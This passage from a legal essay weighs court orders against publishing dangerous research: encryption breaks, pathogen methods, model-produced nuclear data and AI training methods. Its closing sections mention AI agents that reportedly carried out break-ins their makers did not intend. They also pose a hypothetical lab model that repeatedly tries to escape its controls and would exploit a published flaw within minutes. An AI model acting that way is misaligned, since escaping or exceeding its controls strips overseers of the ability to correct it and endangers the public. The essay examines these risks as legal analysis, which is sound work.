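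The mathematician's best evidence against certainty comes from the AI companies. VandeHei reports that they have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. A witness who can say only that cannot swear that damage will surely follow. If the attack takes that much computing power, few attackers can carry it out, and those few are probably governments that could also find it themselves. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The government could point out that researchers expect the attacks to improve, as Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Expected improvements are a reason to upgrade quickly, but they suggest that the worst harm would come later.

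There is also a remedy, which is to switch to post-quantum algorithms. NIST (2026), the federal agency that sets encryption standards, is confident in them and urges organizations to switch faster, starting with their most critical systems. Her paper might even speed up the switch, because a company that has put off an expensive upgrade may act once it sees why the old algorithm fails.

The mathematician could also delay the danger in narrower ways. She could publish the paper without its key step, or post a digital fingerprint of the full text, which would not reveal the result but would let her prove later that she had it on that date. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports giving defenders time before disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay within one country or a few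 laboratories. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.) Giving defenders time is a good reason for the mathematician to wait voluntarily, but a weaker reason to order her to wait, because the order would not bind anyone else who is close to the same result.

On these facts the government should lose. It is right that a finding that is harmless while secret may be dangerous once published, so the two reassuring statements do not settle the case. But the government would still have to prove that a reader could do grave damage before the end of June, and it would need a witness who could describe what the attack costs and which systems it opens. A judge might still sign a temporary restraining order for a few days while she read the secret evidence, much as Gurfein did in 1971.

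### Changing the facts

The result changes if the danger becomes more certain and the alternatives disappear. In the following sequence, each step keeps the changes made before it:

1. The attack costs $100 and takes an hour. Someone will almost certainly use it, so the harm is direct and immediate. But most victims lose private messages or money. That is serious, but it is not clearly the kind of damage to "our Nation or its people" that Stewart had in mind. The case is close, and the government probably still loses.
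2. The same algorithm protects orders to American warships in a conflict, and an enemy is recording the signals. With the paper, the enemy could locate the ships the same day. This is very close to Hughes's troopship. But the navy can switch to another cipher that night, so an order lasting months is unnecessary and the government loses.
3. The ships cannot switch for three weeks. Here the answer changes. If the government also proves that the enemy does not have the method and is unlikely to find it in that time, the court should order the mathematician to withhold it for three weeks.
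4. On the fifth day, a foreign laboratory posts the same method. The order no longer protects anyone, and the judge should lift it.

The third step depends on evidence the government might not want to give. The government would have to tell the judge which cipher the ships use, how long it would take to replace and what it knows about the enemy's code-breaking. It could file this evidence under seal, but the mathematician's lawyers and experts would need to see enough of it to respond. The magazine's experts in the *Progressive* case could not.

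A new statute could matter at the first step. Suppose Congress authorized orders of up to 90 days against publishing attacks on cryptography that critical systems still use. Justice White's 1971 opinion leaves room for a somewhat weaker showing of harm under such a statute. A judge who thought the case close might then grant the order. On the original facts, the statute should make no difference, because the government would still have too little proof of harm.

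If the mathematician had worked for Anthropic or signed a secrecy agreement with it, the company might get an injunction without proving any danger to the nation.

### A method for making a pathogen more dangerous

A dangerous biological method could lead to far more deaths than a broken cipher, and a vaccine takes longer to reach a whole population than a software update does. Congress has authorized injunctions against work on biological weapons in 18 U.S.C. § 177. That law covers people who make or keep biological agents as weapons, or who knowingly help a foreign state or an organization do so. A scientist who publishes a method for other scientists to study would not ordinarily be doing either.

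Lawyers were discussing such papers before AI had much to do with them. They use the term "dual use research of concern" for legitimate biological research that someone could directly misuse to cause grave harm. In one much-discussed case, a team led by the Canadian virologist David Evans rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, in 2016 and 2017. The work took six months, cost about $100,000 and used only what anyone could buy. The team hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, but critics feared that its paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox. Two journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018.

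One position in this legal literature is that courts should lower the burden for stopping a paper that removes an obstacle for a future attacker. Hughes wrote the national security exception in 1931, when people thought of threats mainly as armies and fleets. Supporters of this position argue that a pathogen could now kill more people than either, and that the tools for making one are spreading.

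The exception should not depend on a war, and Stewart's version does not. But the troopship example is persuasive mainly because a known enemy is ready to act and the information needs to stay secret only briefly. To stop the horsepox paper, the government would have had to describe an unknown reader who might acquire the skill, the laboratory and the intention to cause harm at some unknown time. Lowering the burden of proof for that kind of danger would expose much of microbiology to injunctions, because many papers on how diseases spread could help such a reader a little.

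The record so far slightly favors publication. The two bird flu papers of 2012 and the horsepox paper all appeared with their methods. As far as is publicly known, no attack has used those methods, so an injunction against any of the three papers would have prevented none. But a handful of papers over 14 years is weak evidence about an attack that might happen once in a century, and anyone can still read the methods.

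Written help has not been enough for most beginners to complete laboratory work. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted virology-related laboratory tasks. About 5 percent of those who could use language models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those who had only the internet, and chance could easily explain the difference. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so this may no longer hold. The result is also least applicable to trained virologists, the readers who matter most, because they do not need help with basic laboratory work when they read a new method.

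How soon others would find an AI-designed method depends largely on the model that produced it. If anyone can download the model, an order against one author won't stop others who know what to ask from getting the same design. A method that came from an unreleased model and rare experimental data might stay secret for years. An order against a biological method could therefore be more effective than one against a mathematical result, which others can check and extend without a laboratory.

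A narrower arrangement has already worked in a related case. Microsoft scientists found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers' order-screening software often missed them. The scientists worked with suppliers and software makers on a fix before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. A nonprofit holds the sensitive details and decides which researchers may see them, much as the journals had wanted for the bird flu papers.

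Funding rules can also reduce the danger before there is a paper to suppress. Under a May 2025 executive order, scientists who break the federal rules on dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or easier to spread, can lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years. These rules do not apply to someone who works without federal money, and a method that a model designs on a computer may involve no experiment.

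If an author refused every such arrangement, a judge would be in much the same position as Warren. Witnesses would tell her that millions might die, but they could not say who would cause the deaths or when. Under the Stewart test, she should refuse the order. She could decide differently if intelligence officers proved that a particular group had the staff, the materials and a plan, and was waiting only for the method.

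### Nuclear weapon data from a model

Nuclear weapon data is the only one of the six for which Congress has authorized injunctions against disclosure itself. The government reads the Atomic Energy Act to mean that a model's answers can be Restricted Data. Officials take this possibility seriously. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations that it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American warheads. The filter was about 96 percent accurate in early tests.

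An author who publishes a model's answer may not know whether it is right, because models make mistakes and she cannot test a weapon design. That makes it harder to prove she had "reason to believe" the data would help a foreign nation, which the act's lesser offense requires. If the government convinces a judge that the answer is accurate, it also confirms the secret, as it did when it sued *The Progressive*. It could try to avoid confirming it by seeking orders against any such answer, accurate or not, but a wrong design would do little damage.

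Other people may be able to get the same answer from the model. If the model runs on a company's computers, the company can block the question, and an order against one author might then help keep the answer from spreading. If the model is free to download, the order would help very little.

Even a correct design would not give its readers a weapon. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), an analysis of how courts might treat AI regulation, notes that nine states have nuclear weapons and that no widely publicized report shows anyone else with one. Mark and Scher suggest that legal secrecy may have indirectly helped limit their spread. The difficulty of getting plutonium and enriched uranium, which Ray Kidder considered the real limit in 1979, probably mattered more.

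A judge would nevertheless be more likely to grant an order here than in the other five cases, because she could cite a statute, sworn statements from weapons scientists and Warren's opinion. If she applied the Stewart test strictly, she should still usually refuse, because a weapons program takes years and other governments can interrupt it. The exception would be a case like Griswold's hypothetical, in which terrorists already have a device and the publication would let them set it off.

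### Training methods and classified AI research

A new training method causes no harm until someone with enough computing power uses it to build a harmful model. Laboratories also struggle to keep such methods secret. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept the details of its training secret. Within days of each other in January 2025, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, published methods for training similar models. OpenAI's lead in this technique had lasted about four months. Other methods may have stayed secret for longer without outsiders knowing.

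Secrecy about basic research has sometimes mattered a great deal. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some of his colleagues held back papers on nuclear fission. One of these papers, as Mark and Scher recount, showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Publishing the correct measurement might have changed the German program. But the physicists withheld it voluntarily, and secrecy worked largely because their rivals made a mistake. Several laboratories now run experiments on AI training at the same time, so they are less likely to all make the same error.

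Mark and Scher consider a broader policy, under which federal agencies could classify AI research done outside the government. They conclude that using this policy to stop publication would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning a government ban on publishing private speech rather than a licensing rule with procedural safeguards. The government would then have to meet the Stewart test. They think the First Amendment clearly protects academic research on AI and probably protects commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. They think courts would be more likely to uphold a law requiring approval before a company released a model, because they see it as an administrative restraint that clear standards and prompt judicial review could make constitutional.

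Their conclusion about classification is right, but they separate the two kinds of restraint too sharply. The Supreme Court's definition in *Alexander* covers both administrative and judicial orders, and *Bantam Books* applied the heavy presumption against prior restraint to a commission that had no power to issue orders. A rule that researchers may publish only what officials have declassified is also a licensing scheme. It would need the *Freedman* safeguards as well as a sufficient reason for each refusal.

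Mark and Scher also argue from the Pentagon Papers that labeling research classified is not a restraint until the government enforces the label. That makes sense for documents that officials wrote and a newspaper obtained, but it is less convincing for private research. If a law threatens a mathematician with prison for publishing her own work without clearance, she needs a license from the day the law takes effect. *Freedman* suggests she could challenge such a law without first applying for permission.

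### Whether risk from misaligned AI could satisfy the Stewart test

The most ambitious reason for restraining AI research is that it might help someone build a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Mark and Scher think a restraint on this ground would survive only with hard evidence. In September 2025, they found no demonstration of AI destruction and no clear precedent for a restraint based on a speculative risk, even one to human existence. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents have since shown that a model can do serious things its makers did not want, but not that publishing a paper would surely lead to damage on a national scale.

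Mark and Scher contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose destructive power the government could prove. Their comparison leaves out the weak point in the *Progressive* case, which was whether Morland's article would lead to a bomb. Even if a misaligned AI system caused a disaster, a court would still need proof that a particular paper would help cause another.

Suppose the paper describes a much cheaper way to train powerful models. A disaster would require that someone with enough computers use the method, that the resulting system be misaligned, that its makers fail to contain it, and that it then do grave damage. If the chances of these steps were, to invent some numbers, 90, 50, 30 and 50 percent, the overall chance would be about 7 percent. A 7 percent chance of a national catastrophe would count very heavily under the Hand formula, but it is far from "surely". The judge would also have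 to subtract the risk that would remain if an order blocked publication, which could be almost as high if others would find the method within months.

"Irreparable" is the easiest part of the test to satisfy, since people might never regain control of such a system, but "immediate" is harder. Even if a harm counts as occurring once nobody can prevent it, as Sims suggested, this harm can still be prevented after a training method is published. Someone still has to gather the computers and run them, probably for months, and the government can regulate both steps without suppressing a paper.

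Mark and Scher read *Holder* as more accepting of uncertain harms, since the government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. They use the case to defend rules on releasing models, and they expect judges to be more receptive to evidence about biological weapons than about loss of control, which some courts may find too abstract. *Holder* would be less useful against an independent author, because the law it upheld did not restrict independent speech.

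Publishing a flaw in a laboratory's security could come closer to meeting the standard than publishing any training method. Suppose a laboratory is holding a model that has repeatedly tried to escape its controls, and a researcher plans to publish a flaw in those controls. The model can read the web, and in tests it has exploited similar flaws within minutes. Publication would then lead almost directly to an escape that the laboratory might be unable to reverse. The government would still have to prove that the escaped model would do grave damage. Even then, before considering an order against the researcher, a judge should ask why the laboratory had not disconnected the model or repaired the flaw. If the laboratory needed two days to do either safely, a two-day order might be justified.
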